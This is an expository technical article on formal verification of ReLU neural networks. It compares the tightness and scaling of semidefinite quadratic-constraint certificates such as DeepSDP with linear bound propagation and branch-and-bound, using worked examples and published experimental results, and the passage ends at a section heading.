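# Quadratic-constraint certificates and linear relaxations for neural networks: measured tightness and scaling

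## Two ways to bound a neural network, and how their looseness is measured

Neural network verification is the branch of formal methods that tries to prove that a statement about a trained network holds for every input in some set. For example, the statement may be that changing each pixel by at most a few grey levels never changes an image classifier's answer, or that a small network steering a vehicle never issues a command outside a safe range. Testing cannot prove such a statement because the possible inputs are effectively infinite, as Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020) point out in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*. Attacks, which search for a bad input, cannot prove it either, because a better search might find one that they missed.

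Exact methods exist, but the problem is NP-complete for the most common kind of network, and their worst-case running time grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Most practical methods therefore work on a relaxation, a simpler problem whose feasible set contains every true behaviour of the network and usually some impossible ones. If this larger set contains no violation, the network is safe. If it does contain one, the result is inconclusive, because the violation may be a behaviour the network cannot produce. The gap between the bound a method proves and the true worst case is its conservatism, or looseness.

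Linear relaxations bound each neuron between straight lines and run on networks with millions of parameters. Quadratic-constraint certificates describe each neuron with quadratic equations and inequalities, and require solving a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation problem over matrices. Their bounds are usually tighter but take far more computation. Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SDP-CROWN*, put the practical limit for semidefinite programs at about ten thousand neurons, even with the best solvers and hardware acceleration. Researchers disagree about whether the extra tightness is worth the computation.

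### The network and the question

A feedforward ReLU network with m hidden layers computes, for k = 1, …, m,

z⁽ᵏ⁾ = W⁽ᵏ⁾y⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ᵏ⁾,  y⁽ᵏ⁾ = ReLU(z⁽ᵏ⁾) = max(z⁽ᵏ⁾, 0),

starting from the input y⁽⁰⁾ = x and ending with f(x) = W⁽ᵐ⁺¹⁾y⁽ᵐ⁾ + b⁽ᵐ⁺¹⁾. Training fixes the weight matrices W and the bias vectors b. ReLU, the rectified linear unit, acts on each coordinate separately: it passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. Everything else in the network is linear, so the whole difficulty of verification sits in the ReLUs.

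Given a set X of inputs and a vector c, the verification question asks for

γ* = the maximum of cᵀf(x) over all x in X.

For a classifier, c subtracts the score of the correct class from the score of one wrong class. If γ* is negative for every wrong class, no input in X changes the label. For a controller, c is a direction in the space of commands, and γ* measures how far the command can go in that direction. The literature mostly uses two shapes of X. Pixel-wise (ℓ∞) perturbations form a box around a given input x̂, with |xᵢ − x̂ᵢ| ≤ ε for each coordinate. Euclidean (ℓ2) perturbations form a ball, ‖x − x̂‖₂ ≤ ρ.

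A relaxation returns some γ ≥ γ*. Liu and colleagues call such a method sound, because whatever it proves is true, but not complete, because it must sometimes return "unknown".

### Straight lines

Suppose that a neuron's input z lies between l and u. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU passes z through unchanged, and if u ≤ 0 it outputs zero. Either way it is linear over the range, and a relaxation loses nothing. Only an unstable neuron, with l < 0 < u, causes trouble. The smallest convex region that contains its graph is a triangle:

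y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The third line is the chord from (l, 0) to (u, u). Replacing every unstable ReLU with such a triangle turns the verification question into a linear program.

A general-purpose solver is slow on a linear program with a variable for every neuron of a large network. Bound propagation does without the solver. It keeps only two lines per neuron, the chord above and a line y ≥ αz below, with a slope α between 0 and 1, and then runs backwards through the layers:

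1. Write the objective as aᵀy⁽ᵐ⁾ plus a constant, where a is the product of the transposed last weight matrix and c.
2. Go through the neurons of the layer. Where the coefficient aᵢ is positive, replace yᵢ by its upper line; where it is negative, replace yᵢ by its lower line. Either replacement can only raise the total, so the result is still a valid upper bound, and it is now linear in z⁽ᵐ⁾.
3. Substitute z⁽ᵐ⁾ = W⁽ᵐ⁾y⁽ᵐ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ᵐ⁾. This produces new coefficients on the layer before. Repeat step 2 there, and so on down to the input.
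4. What remains is gᵀx + h for some vector g and number h. Its maximum over the box is gᵀx̂ + ε‖g‖₁ + h, where ‖g‖₁ adds up the absolute values of g. Over the ball it is gᵀx̂ + ρ‖g‖₂ + h, with the ordinary length of g.

All of this is matrix multiplication, so it runs well on graphics processors. The limits l and u of each neuron, called the intermediate bounds, come from separate backward passes, one started at each neuron, so the total work grows with the square of the depth. Methods in this family differ mostly in how they choose α. Early ones gave the lower line the same slope as the chord. CROWN picks the slope from l and u. Its successor, α-CROWN, tunes the slopes together with the intermediate bounds by gradient ascent, as its developers explain in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, the report on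 an annual contest between verifiers.

Choosing better slopes can bring bound propagation closer to the optimum of the linear program with triangles, but not past it. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) proved in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that this limit applies to methods that relax each activation separately over a range of inputs, whether they work with the activations directly or with Lagrange multipliers.

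### Quadratic constraints

A ReLU also has an exact description without any kink. The equation y = max(z, 0) holds if and only if

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y² = yz.

The last condition, y(y − z) = 0, means that y is either 0 or z, and the first two force it to be the larger of them. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) built its relaxation on these three conditions, and *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (2020) also uses them. The input set can be written with quadratic inequalities too. A box gives one per coordinate, (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ + ε)(x̂ᵢ + ε − xᵢ) ≥ 0, and a ball needs only one, ρ² − ‖x − x̂‖₂² ≥ 0.

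The S-procedure, a tool from robust control, turns such a list into a proof. Stack a 1, the input and all the hidden activations into one long vector v. Every condition then reads vᵀQᵢv ≥ 0, or = 0 for the equations, with a known matrix Qᵢ. Now look for a number γ and multipliers τᵢ, nonnegative for inequalities and of either sign for equations, such that

γ − cᵀf(x) − Σ τᵢ vᵀQᵢv ≥ 0

for every vector v that begins with a 1, whether or not the network could produce it. For a v that the network does produce, the sum is nonnegative, so γ ≥ cᵀf(x), and γ is a proven bound. The left-hand side is itself a quadratic form vᵀMv, and it is nonnegative for all v exactly when the matrix M is positive semidefinite, that is, has no negative eigenvalue. Since M depends linearly on γ and the τᵢ, this requirement is a linear matrix inequality. Minimising γ subject to it is a semidefinite program.

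Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints*, write the condition as one matrix inequality for the whole network and call the resulting program DeepSDP. The matrix is the sum of three parts, one each for the input set, the activations and the property to prove. It has a row for every input and every hidden neuron, and its size accounts for most of the computation.

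The rewriting of the ReLU is exact, so the looseness comes from elsewhere. Raghunathan and colleagues approach the same kind of program from the opposite side, which makes the looseness easier to see. They collect all products of entries of v in a matrix P = vvᵀ. The quadratic conditions become linear in P, and the only difficult requirement left is that P have rank one. They drop it and require only that P be positive semidefinite. A positive semidefinite matrix with a 1 in its corner contains the average products of the entries of some random vector v, so after the relaxation the equation y² = yz need only hold on average.

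### Two neurons by hand

Take two inputs and two hidden neurons,

y₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂),  y₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

and maximise y₁ + y₂. Raghunathan and colleagues use this pair on a box to compare the two relaxations. The sum y₁ + y₂ equals the largest of 0, x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂ and 2x₁, so its true maximum is 2 on the box |x₁|, |x₂| ≤ 1 and also 2 on the unit ball. The point (1, 0) attains it in both cases.

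The triangles come first. On the box, z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂ each range from −2 to 2, so the chord is y ≤ z/2 + 1. Both coefficients in the objective are positive, and one backward step gives

y₁ + y₂ ≤ (z₁ + z₂)/2 + 2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

Solving the full linear program would not tighten the bound, because at x = (1, 0) the values y₁ = y₂ = 3/2 lie in both triangles. On the ball, each z ranges only from −√2 to √2, so the chord becomes y ≤ z/2 + √2/2 and the bound is x₁ + √2 ≤ 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41.

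For the quadratic route, add the two neuron equations y₁² = y₁z₁ and y₂² = y₂z₂, and write s = y₁ + y₂ and d = y₁ − y₂. The left side is (s² + d²)/2 and the right side is x₁s + x₂d. Doubling and completing the squares gives

(s − x₁)² + (d − x₂)² = x₁² + x₂².

So (s, d) lies on a circle around (x₁, x₂) that passes through the origin, and s can be at most x₁ + √(x₁² + x₂²). On the ball this is at most 1 + 1 = 2, the true value. On the box it is at most 1 + √2.

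| | Box | Unit ball |
|---|---|---|
| True maximum | 2 | 2 |
| Triangles | 3 | 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41 |
| Quadratic constraints | 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41 | 2 |

The bound on the ball has an explicit S-procedure certificate, with every multiplier equal to 1:

2 − s = (1 − x₁² − x₂²) + (y₁z₁ − y₁²) + (y₂z₂ − y₂²) + ½[(s − x₁ − 1)² + (d − x₂)² + (x₁ − 1)² + x₂²].

This identity holds for any four numbers x₁, x₂, y₁, y₂. When the numbers come from the network on an input in the ball, the first bracket is nonnegative and the next two are zero. The squares cannot be negative, so s ≤ 2.

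With these constraints, no choice of multipliers gives a bound below 1 + √2 on the box, because the constraints only have to hold on average over inputs. For example, suppose the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1) have equal weight, and their true activations, (2, 0) and (0, 2), are replaced with about (1.71, 0.71) and (0.71, 1.71). For each neuron, y² − yz is then +0.5 at one input and −0.5 at the other, so y² − yz = 0 holds on average, and y₁ + y₂ equals 1 + √2 at both inputs.

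The two methods are equally tight here on each neuron taken alone, because when the input range is symmetric about zero, the quadratic constraints on a single ReLU reproduce the triangle's chord exactly. They differ in how they treat the two neurons together. Since z₁² + z₂² = 2(x₁² + x₂²), the sum of the squared neuron inputs is at most 4 on the box and 2 on the ball. The triangles allow both squares to reach that limit at the same time, whereas the quadratic constraints add the two neurons' equations together and so bound the sum.

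For a single neuron whose input range is not centered on zero, the linear relaxation is tighter. If z runs from −1 to 3, then at z = 1 the true output is 1, the chord allows values up to 1.5, and the quadratic constraints allow values up to about 1.62. Raghunathan and colleagues note that the linear relaxation is tighter for a single ReLU, and Salman and colleagues conclude that neither relaxation is always tighter. The advantage of quadratic constraints therefore applies to groups of neurons, and it can fail for individual neurons unless the program also includes the chords.

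A linear bound can still be exact in this example. Here y₁ + y₂ − x₁ equals the larger of |x₁| and |x₂|, so the single linear bound y₁ + y₂ ≤ x₁ + 1 is valid on both sets and gives exactly 2 on both. Bound propagation finds the same slope but a larger constant, because it computes two constants separately and adds them. Better linear bounds are therefore possible. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gives one that is still built neuron by neuron but is tighter than the triangle relaxation.

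Which method is looser depends on the shape of the input set. A box constrains each coordinate separately, as the triangles do, but quadratic constraints describe it awkwardly. The bound above uses the box only through x₁ ≤ 1 and x₁² + x₂² ≤ 2, and the second condition alone describes the larger disc around it. A ball couples the coordinates, and one quadratic inequality describes it exactly. The triangles, however, hold over a whole square of values (z₁, z₂) whose corners lie √2 times as far out as any point the ball can reach. In n dimensions the factor is √n, which causes the difficulty that Chiu and colleagues report for linear bounds under Euclidean perturbations in large networks.

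Quadratic certificates tend to be tighter for one hidden layer than for several. Zhang (2020), in *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, studied a related attack problem, finding the smallest Euclidean change to the input that brings the output within a given distance of a target. He proved that the semidefinite relaxation is exact for one hidden layer under mild conditions and explained why it is usually loose for several. Linear relaxations also loosen with depth. Salman and colleagues name two sources of looseness besides the lost coupling. A loose range in an early layer widens the ranges in every later layer, and each unstable neuron adds a little looseness.

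### How comparisons measure looseness

The most direct measure of looseness is the gap to the exact optimum, (γ − γ*)/γ*. Computing γ* usually requires a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), which gives each unstable ReLU an on/off variable and searches over the combinations. This search quickly becomes too slow. On random networks with ten inputs, Fazlyab and colleagues found that the exact solver needed 0.04 seconds on average for one hidden layer and 26 seconds for two. They list no exact values for three to five layers, so at those depths their comparison ranks the methods but does not show how far any of them is from the optimum. Salman and colleagues gave the solver an hour per problem on a normally trained digit classifier with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. At a pixel-wise perturbation of 0.05, it could determine only that between 53% and 94% of test images are misclassified or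 open to attack. Researchers often substitute the strongest attack they can find for the missing optimum, in which case part of the measured gap may come from the weakness of the attack.

Verified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that the method proves robust at a given perturbation size. The true robust accuracy lies between the verified accuracy and the accuracy under attack. Splitting often makes verified accuracies hard to compare. Branch-and-bound splits a hard case into easier ones, for instance by the sign of an unstable neuron, and bounds each separately, so a verifier that splits can make up for a loose relaxation with search. Comparing such a verifier with a semidefinite program solved once mixes the effects of the relaxation, the search and the time limit. Chiu and colleagues separate these effects by running both α-CROWN, which does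 not split, and β-CROWN, which does.

Training matters nearly as much for this measure. With their tightest linear program, Salman and colleagues verified 82.8% of test digits at a perturbation of 0.1 on a network trained against a linear bound, but only 38.4% on a network of the same architecture trained against attacks. The exact solver verified at least 65.6% on the second network, so verified accuracy can be low because the relaxation is loose, even when the network is robust on many more digits.

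The certified radius is the largest perturbation size at which a method can still prove its result for a given input, and methods find it by binary search. It gives more information than a yes or no at one fixed size, but it is sensitive to the intermediate bounds. Salman and colleagues isolate this effect by using the same triangle relaxation of each ReLU in three ways. LP-GREEDY uses backward passes throughout. LP-LAST keeps the intermediate bounds from those passes but solves the final linear program exactly. LP-ALL also solves a linear program for every neuron. In their robust-error tests on the attack-trained digit network at perturbation size 0.1, going from LP-GREEDY to LP-ALL cut the share of images left unproved from 71.3% to 61.6%.

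Quadratic methods need the ranges too. Fazlyab and colleagues compute theirs with interval arithmetic, which takes about the least computation of any source, and remark that tighter ranges would make the quadratic description less conservative. A comparison that gives one method tighter ranges attributes to its relaxation an improvement that came from the preprocessing. In the radius experiment, the values from all three variants on digits were 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the smallest successful attack for networks trained normally or against attacks. The experiment covered only ten images from each dataset because LP-ALL takes so much computation.

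For controllers, the natural object to bound is the reachable set, meaning all outputs over X or, in a closed loop, all states the system can reach after a given number of steps. A method encloses this set in a polygon or an ellipse, and its looseness is measured by comparing the area of the enclosure with the area that sampled trajectories cover. Fazlyab and colleagues plot such enclosures for networks with two inputs and two outputs, where a search over the whole input set is feasible. Samples always cover too little, and in higher dimensions they miss the extremes, so the comparison then overstates the looseness of the bound. The enclosing shape also adds looseness, since a six-sided polygon leaves spare area around a curved set even if every side touches it. Over several steps the errors compound, because the enclosure from one step usually serves as the starting set for the next.

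Runtime is perhaps the hardest measure to compare across papers. Fazlyab and colleagues solved their semidefinite programs on a personal computer with five cores and 8 GB of memory. Salman and colleagues ran their experiments on a cluster of 1,000 processor nodes and used more than 22 processor-years. Bound propagation usually runs on a graphics processor. Because the machines differ so much, the ratio of two reported runtimes is a poor way to compare the algorithms.

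The verification contest handles this with rules. Teams choose among cloud machines of equal cost, some with a graphics processor and one with 64 processor cores instead. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets a time limit for each problem, and the organisers adjust the limits for each tool's start-up time, which they measure on tiny networks. Kaulen and colleagues note that the correct answer is generally not known in advance, so when tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to produce a concrete counterexample. In 2025 the contest gave no bonus for speed, and every proof finished within the limit earned ten points.

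## The case for quadratic constraints

Fazlyab and colleagues judge a certification method on how tight its bounds are, how much computation it takes, and how many kinds of network it covers. They acknowledge that these goals conflict and that the right compromise depends on the task, since training a robust network requires fast bounds and verifying the safety of a finished one requires tight bounds. They built DeepSDP for verification. They claim that it handles many activations, input sets and properties in one framework, and that users can trade computation for tightness by adding or removing constraints. They also claim that the constraints capture how neurons' values vary together, which they expect to matter most in deep networks.

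### One framework for many networks

DeepSDP covers many activations because it needs to know little more than their slopes. Take two points (z, y) and (z′, y′) on the graph of an activation, and suppose that the line through them always has a slope between α and β. Then

(y − y′ − α(z − z′)) (y − y′ − β(z − z′)) ≤ 0,

which is a quadratic constraint. ReLU, sigmoid and tanh all satisfy it with α = 0 and β = 1.

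Quadratic constraints also describe the input set, which can be a ball, a box or a polytope. A polytope with m faces needs up to m(m − 1)/2 multipliers. The property to prove can be any quadratic inequality relating the input and output. Xue, Lindemann and Alur (2022) give the example of proving that ‖f(x)‖₂ never exceeds κ‖x‖₂ in *Chordal Sparsity for SDP-based Neural Network Verification*, which splits DeepSDP's large matrix inequality into smaller ones. They regard this freedom in choosing the property as a distinguishing advantage of semidefinite methods.

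The framework suits ReLU because ReLU's graph lies on the boundary of the region y(y − z) ≤ 0, so the inequality can be replaced with an equation. The tanh curve runs through the inside of that region, and the inequality alone also allows many points off the curve. Fazlyab and colleagues suggest intersecting several such regions or using a known input range to narrow the slope bounds. But all their experiments use ReLU, so they don't show how loose the description is for other activations.

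The user trades computation for tightness by choosing the number of multipliers. For n hidden ReLUs, the basic description has three multipliers per neuron. Constraints on pairs of neurons can add up to n(n − 1)/2 more, and the user can include any subset of them. Extra constraints do not always help. A box in d dimensions satisfies 2d² − d quadratic inequalities, but d of them describe it exactly, and adding the others did not tighten the bounds.

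### DeepSDP against a linear bound

For their main comparison, Fazlyab and colleagues generated 100 random networks at each depth from one to five hidden layers, all with ten inputs and one output. They drew the weights and biases from a normal distribution and used a box of radius ε = 0.2 around the all-ones vector as the input set. For each network, they computed the exact maximum of the output by mixed-integer programming where the solver could find it. They also computed three upper bounds on that maximum, using DeepSDP, the earlier semidefinite relaxation of Raghunathan and colleagues (SDR), and a linear relaxation (LP). The table gives the means over the 100 networks.

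| | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact maximum | 1.07 | 2.04 | – | – | – |
| DeepSDP bound | 1.12 | 2.52 | 11.08 | 47.74 | 218.8 |
| SDR bound | 1.13 | 2.74 | 12.21 | 54.15 | 266.3 |
| LP bound | 1.81 | 7.62 | 50.60 | 368.65 | 3004.9 |
| DeepSDP time (s) | 0.82 | 8.26 | 34.18 | 78.95 | 164.63 |
| SDR time (s) | 0.55 | 4.71 | 31.20 | 94.74 | 207.77 |

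They list no times for the linear bound and call them negligible.

At one layer, the mean DeepSDP bound is about 5% above the exact mean, and the linear bound is 69% above it. At two layers, the figures are 24% and 274%. The ratio of the linear bound to DeepSDP's rises from 1.6 at one layer to 13.7 at five, growing by a factor of 1.5 to 1.9 with each added layer. These results are strong evidence that DeepSDP's bounds are tighter than the linear ones, but weaker evidence on almost everything else.

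The true looseness at depth is unknown because there are no exact values beyond two layers. DeepSDP's bound grows more than fourfold with every layer after the second, while the exact mean only doubles from the first layer to the second. Some of the later growth may be real, because the scale of the weights depends on the number of inputs, not the layer width, so in wide layers the output itself grows with depth. An attack would have given a lower limit on the true maximum, but the comparison includes none, so 218.8 could be close to the true value or many times too high. Fazlyab and colleagues do not state the width of the hidden layers for this experiment, but the two they describe just before it use 100 and 10 neurons per layer.

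The linear baseline was weak. It was Wong and Kolter's 2018 bound, which uses duality to bound the linear program from above with one backward pass instead of solving it, so it can be looser than the triangle relaxation itself. It also predates α-CROWN's optimised slopes.

Tightness also depends on the neurons' ranges, which come from interval arithmetic. Interval arithmetic ignores all dependence between neurons, so the ranges widen quickly with depth. DeepSDP's ReLU constraints use a range only to decide whether a neuron is always on, always off or unstable. The triangle relaxation also uses the range to set the height of its chord, which is −ul/(u − l) at z = 0. If the linear baseline started from the same ranges, their widening loosened its bounds much more than it loosened DeepSDP's.

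At five layers, the linear bound is 11.3 times the SDR bound, which is only 1.2 times the DeepSDP bound. Most of DeepSDP's gain over the linear bound therefore comes from the three conditions per ReLU and the single matrix inequality linking them, which both semidefinite programs share.

### Why linear looseness compounds with depth

If a neuron's input z ranges from −r to r, its true output at z = 0 is 0, but the triangle allows any value up to r/2. A neuron in the next layer sums n such outputs with weights wᵢ. When every z is zero, the true sum is zero, but the relaxation allows it to be as large as the sum of wᵢr/2 over the positive weights. These errors don't cancel, because each neuron can take its worst value independently of the others. For random weights of typical size 1/√n, the total is of order √n·r.

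This error widens the range of the next neuron, which raises the chord, so the next layer starts with a larger r and adds an error proportional to it. The wider range can also cause a neuron that is always on or always off to be treated as unstable. The errors multiply from layer to layer rather than add.

Quadratic constraints bound the norm of a layer's whole activation vector. Summing y² = yz over the layer gives ‖y‖₂² = yᵀz, and hence ‖y‖₂ ≤ ‖z‖₂, where y is the activation vector and z is the vector of inputs to the layer. The next weight matrix can increase this norm by at most a factor of its largest singular value, which is about 2 for a square random matrix with entries of size 1/√n, regardless of width. The semidefinite bound still loosens with depth, but not by a factor of order √n at each layer.

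*Training Safe Neural Networks with Global SDP Bounds* (Soletskyi and Dalrymple, 2024) proves a version of this for wide random networks. On a box of radius ε in d dimensions, the semidefinite bound grows at most in proportion to ε√d for any fixed number of layers. Even with a single hidden layer, the linear program and α-CROWN give bounds that grow at least in proportion to εd. The gap is a factor of order √d, and no choice of slopes removes it. The paper also gives order εd for linear bounds on a Euclidean ball, which looks too high. If each neuron's range is computed over the ball itself, the range is of order ε and the linear bound is of order ε√d. The paper's semidefinite bound on the ball does not grow with d, so the linear bound is still looser by a factor of order √d.

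### Constraints on pairs of neurons

All of this coupling comes from the matrix inequality, with multipliers for single neurons only. DeepSDP can add explicit constraints on pairs. Every neuron applies the same function, so any two neurons i and j, in the same layer or in different ones, give two points on the same graph. The slope condition then becomes

(yᵢ − yⱼ)(yᵢ − yⱼ − (zᵢ − zⱼ)) ≤ 0,

with one nonnegative multiplier per pair. Fazlyab and colleagues call these constraints repeated nonlinearities. They compare a deep network to a dynamical system that applies the same nonlinearity at every time step, with the layers as the steps.

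A small network shows what such a constraint can add. Let x lie between −1 and 1, and let

p = ReLU(x),  q = ReLU(−x),  r = ReLU(p − q).

Since p − q = x, the deeper neuron repeats the first one, and r − p is always 0. Without pair constraints, however, the program proves only r − p ≤ 1. The assignment that reaches this bound weights x = 1 and x = −1 equally and sets p = x and q = −x, with r = 2 at x = 1 and r = 0 at x = −1. Each neuron equation holds at both inputs. The outputs p and q are each negative at one input, but the program checks only their averages, which are zero.

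The pair constraint between p and q, which share a layer, holds for this assignment, so adding it changes nothing. The assignment violates the constraint between p and r because, at x = −1, the deeper neuron receives −2 and outputs 0, while the first neuron receives −1 and outputs −1. A ReLU never gives a higher output for a lower input. Adding this one constraint excludes the assignment and lowers the bound.

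The experiments show the same pattern. Fazlyab and colleagues saw no loss of tightness when they removed the pair constraints within each layer, but found those across layers very effective. They tested the pair constraints directly on random networks with two inputs, two outputs and ten neurons per layer, enclosing the output set in a six-sided polygon with and without the constraints. The constraints shrank the polygon, mainly in the deeper networks, but the paper shows this only in plots, without numbers. The table above allows an indirect estimate because SDR has no pair constraints. DeepSDP's bound is 1% lower than SDR's at one layer and 18% lower at five. If the pair constraints account for that difference, they are worth having, but they contribute far less than the matrix inequality.

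DeepSDP may still be inexact within a layer where no gain was found. In *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks*, Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2025) treat the pair constraints as optional cuts and study when DeepSDP is exact without them for one hidden layer. They give conditions for a single neuron and for a box in which each input feeds its own neuron, and they state that DeepSDP is always exact when the input set is a ball.

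The claim about balls is too strong. Let w₁, w₂, w₃ be unit vectors in the plane at 0°, 60° and 120°, and let six neurons compute ReLU(wᵢᵀx) and ReLU(−wᵢᵀx). Their sum is |w₁ᵀx| + |w₂ᵀx| + |w₃ᵀx|, which is at most 2 on the unit ball. Let the inputs (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) have equal weight, and let every neuron's output be y = (z + 1/√2)/2. For each neuron z² averages ½, so y(y − z) = (½ − z²)/4 averages zero. All the conditions hold on average, but the sum is 3/√2 ≈ 2.12 at every input, above the true maximum of 2. The pair constraints do not rule out this assignment, because it puts all six neurons on one line of slope ½, which every pair constraint permits.

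The pair constraint above is valid because it follows directly from the slopes of one fixed function. Xue and colleagues, however, use only single-neuron multipliers in their basic formulation and state, citing a counterexample, that no others are valid for activations of this kind. Their objection does hold for a similar constraint that compares two runs of the same network, as bounds on a network's sensitivity do. Suppose the inputs of two neurons both rise by 1 between the runs, with one neuron on and the other off. Their outputs then change by 1 and 0, and with changes in place of values the left-hand side is (1 − 0)(1 − 0 − 0) = 1, which is not ≤ 0.

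The practical obstacle is the number of pairs. A network with five layers of 100 neurons has 1,500 single-neuron multipliers and 124,750 pairs. Fazlyab and colleagues consider coupling all neurons infeasible even for medium-sized networks. They report that most pairs were redundant in their experiments, but they had no way to tell in advance which would matter. Xue and colleagues partly address the problem by showing that constraints between adjacent layers fit into their faster decomposition of DeepSDP without changing its structure.

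### Later tests on trained networks and against optimised linear bounds

Soletskyi and Dalrymple repeated the comparison with α-CROWN as the linear method and with trained as well as random networks. Their semidefinite program is of the SDR type, without pair constraints. The trained networks distinguished points on two concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3, or on the surfaces of two nested boxes, and each hidden layer was three times as wide as the input. The region to verify was the whole unit ball or unit box. They measured the gap between each bound and the best attack they could find, which on small networks came very close to the exact maximum. In almost all cases α-CROWN's gap was about ten times the semidefinite one. Both gaps were much wider on trained networks than on random ones. The ranking in the DeepSDP table therefore holds with a better linear baseline and trained weights,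 but tests on random networks make both methods look too tight.

They also tested whether linear bounds combined with branch-and-bound could match the semidefinite bound. On random networks with 10 to 20 inputs and neurons per layer, several verifiers of this kind began to have difficulty proving an equally good bound over the unit box. Soletskyi and Dalrymple then trained classifiers with two hidden layers so that the semidefinite program could prove that no point in the unit ball gets the label of the outer sphere. With 5 inputs, the semidefinite program and α,β-CROWN, which adds branch-and-bound to α-CROWN, both verified this in 0.4 seconds. With 7 inputs they took 0.6 and 14.3 seconds respectively, and with 10 inputs they took 2.4 and 7,484 seconds. For larger networks, times are reported only for the semidefinite program, up to 163 seconds for 40 inputs and 240 hidden neurons.

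These times favour the semidefinite program because each network had been trained to suit that program's bound. Training against a linear bound biases the comparison the other way, as it did for the digit classifiers of Salman and colleagues. The gap experiments have neither bias because they used networks trained without either bound.

On larger networks, the evidence covers only the constant terms of the linear bounds. For Euclidean perturbations, Chiu and colleagues compared α-CROWN's constants with constants derived from a semidefinite relaxation. The semidefinite constants were consistently tighter, and on convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, α-CROWN's constants loosened sharply as the perturbation radius grew.

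Quadratic constraints are not the tightest option either. Azuma and colleagues describe DeepSDP as less accurate than other verification methods, citing a 2021 paper by Newton and Papachristodoulou that used polynomial optimisation.

The case for quadratic constraints probably depends on the size of the region. Soletskyi and Dalrymple chose regions that cover the entire inner class, because proofs of safe control must hold over a whole set of states. They concede that for the small perturbations common in robustness tests, linear bounds may be accurate enough and the semidefinite program unnecessary.

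## The case for linear bounds with splitting

Researchers who work on bound propagation accept that one linear bound is usually looser than one semidefinite bound, but argue that linear bounds with splitting can give a tighter answer in the same time. On a modest network, a graphics processor can finish a backward pass in milliseconds and run thousands in parallel. While a semidefinite solver works on a single program, a verifier with linear bounds can tune its bound, split the problem into many smaller ones and bound each one. The relaxation tightens as the pieces shrink. *Fast and Complete* (2020) introduced α-CROWN to bound the subproblems in this kind of search and reported speedups of up to five times over the best verifiers of its day.

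### Tuning the slopes

Methods before α-CROWN chose the slope α of the lower line from the neuron's range alone, but the best slope also depends on the objective. For example, consider maximising z₁/4 − y₁ for the first neuron of the earlier example, y₁ = ReLU(z₁), where z₁ = x₁ + x₂ lies between −2 and 2. The true maximum is 0, at z₁ = 0. Since y₁ has a negative coefficient, the bound uses the lower line αz₁ and equals the maximum of (1/4 − α)z₁, which is 2|1/4 − α|. Slopes of 0, 1/2 and 1 give bounds of 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, while a slope of 1/4 gives the true maximum of 0.

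No simple formula gives the best slopes in a deep network, but the software used to train networks can differentiate the final bound with respect to all the slopes. α-CROWN uses this gradient to adjust the slopes of all unstable neurons at once. Each setting along the way gives a valid bound, so the optimization can stop at any time. Also optimizing the intermediate bounds narrows the neurons' ranges and lowers their chords.

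### Splitting the box

Tuning the slopes does not improve the bound for the earlier problem of maximising y₁ + y₂ on the box |x₁|, |x₂| ≤ 1, where the triangle relaxation gave 3 and the true maximum is 2. Both coefficients are positive, so the bound uses only the chords, which have no free slope to tune. A chord gets lower only when the neuron's range narrows.

Splitting the box into four quadrants narrows the ranges. Where x₁ and x₂ both lie between 0 and 1, z₁ cannot be negative, so y₁ = z₁ exactly. The other input, z₂ = x₁ − x₂, now lies between −1 and 1, so y₂ ≤ z₂/2 + 1/2. The sum is at most

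x₁ + x₂ + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1/2 = 3x₁/2 + x₂/2 + 1/2 ≤ 2.5.

By symmetry, the quadrant with x₁ positive and x₂ negative also gives 2.5. Where x₁ is negative, one neuron is always off and the chord bound on the other is at most 1. The bound for the whole box is therefore 2.5, still slightly worse than the 2.41 from quadratic constraints. Halving the sides again lowers the bound to 2.25, and each further round halves the excess over 2.

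A verifier does not need to refine the whole box evenly. Branch-and-bound works as follows:

1. Bound the whole problem. If the bound meets the target, stop.
2. Otherwise split the problem into cases that together cover it.
3. Bound all the cases in one batch and discard those that meet the target.
4. Split the remaining cases and return to step 3, until none remain, an attack finds a real violation, or time runs out.

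Suppose the target is y₁ + y₂ ≤ 2.1. A uniform grid fine enough to prove it has 16 × 16 = 256 squares. Branch-and-bound computes only 29 bounds, because in each round only the two squares touching the corners (1, 1) and (1, −1) need further splitting. If branch-and-bound runs out of time, the largest bound over all the unsplit squares is still valid for the whole box.

We can also split on the signs of the neuron inputs z₁ and z₂. If z₁ ≤ 0, then y₁ = 0 and the chord of y₂ gives at most 2. If z₁ ≥ 0, then y₁ = z₁, but the bound is still 3, at the corner (1, 1), so the first split does not improve the overall bound. Splitting this case on the sign of z₂ gives y₁ + y₂ = 2x₁ ≤ 2 when z₂ ≥ 0 and y₁ + y₂ = x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2 when z₂ ≤ 0. Proving the exact value, 2, takes five bounds in total.

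### Making the bound respect the signs

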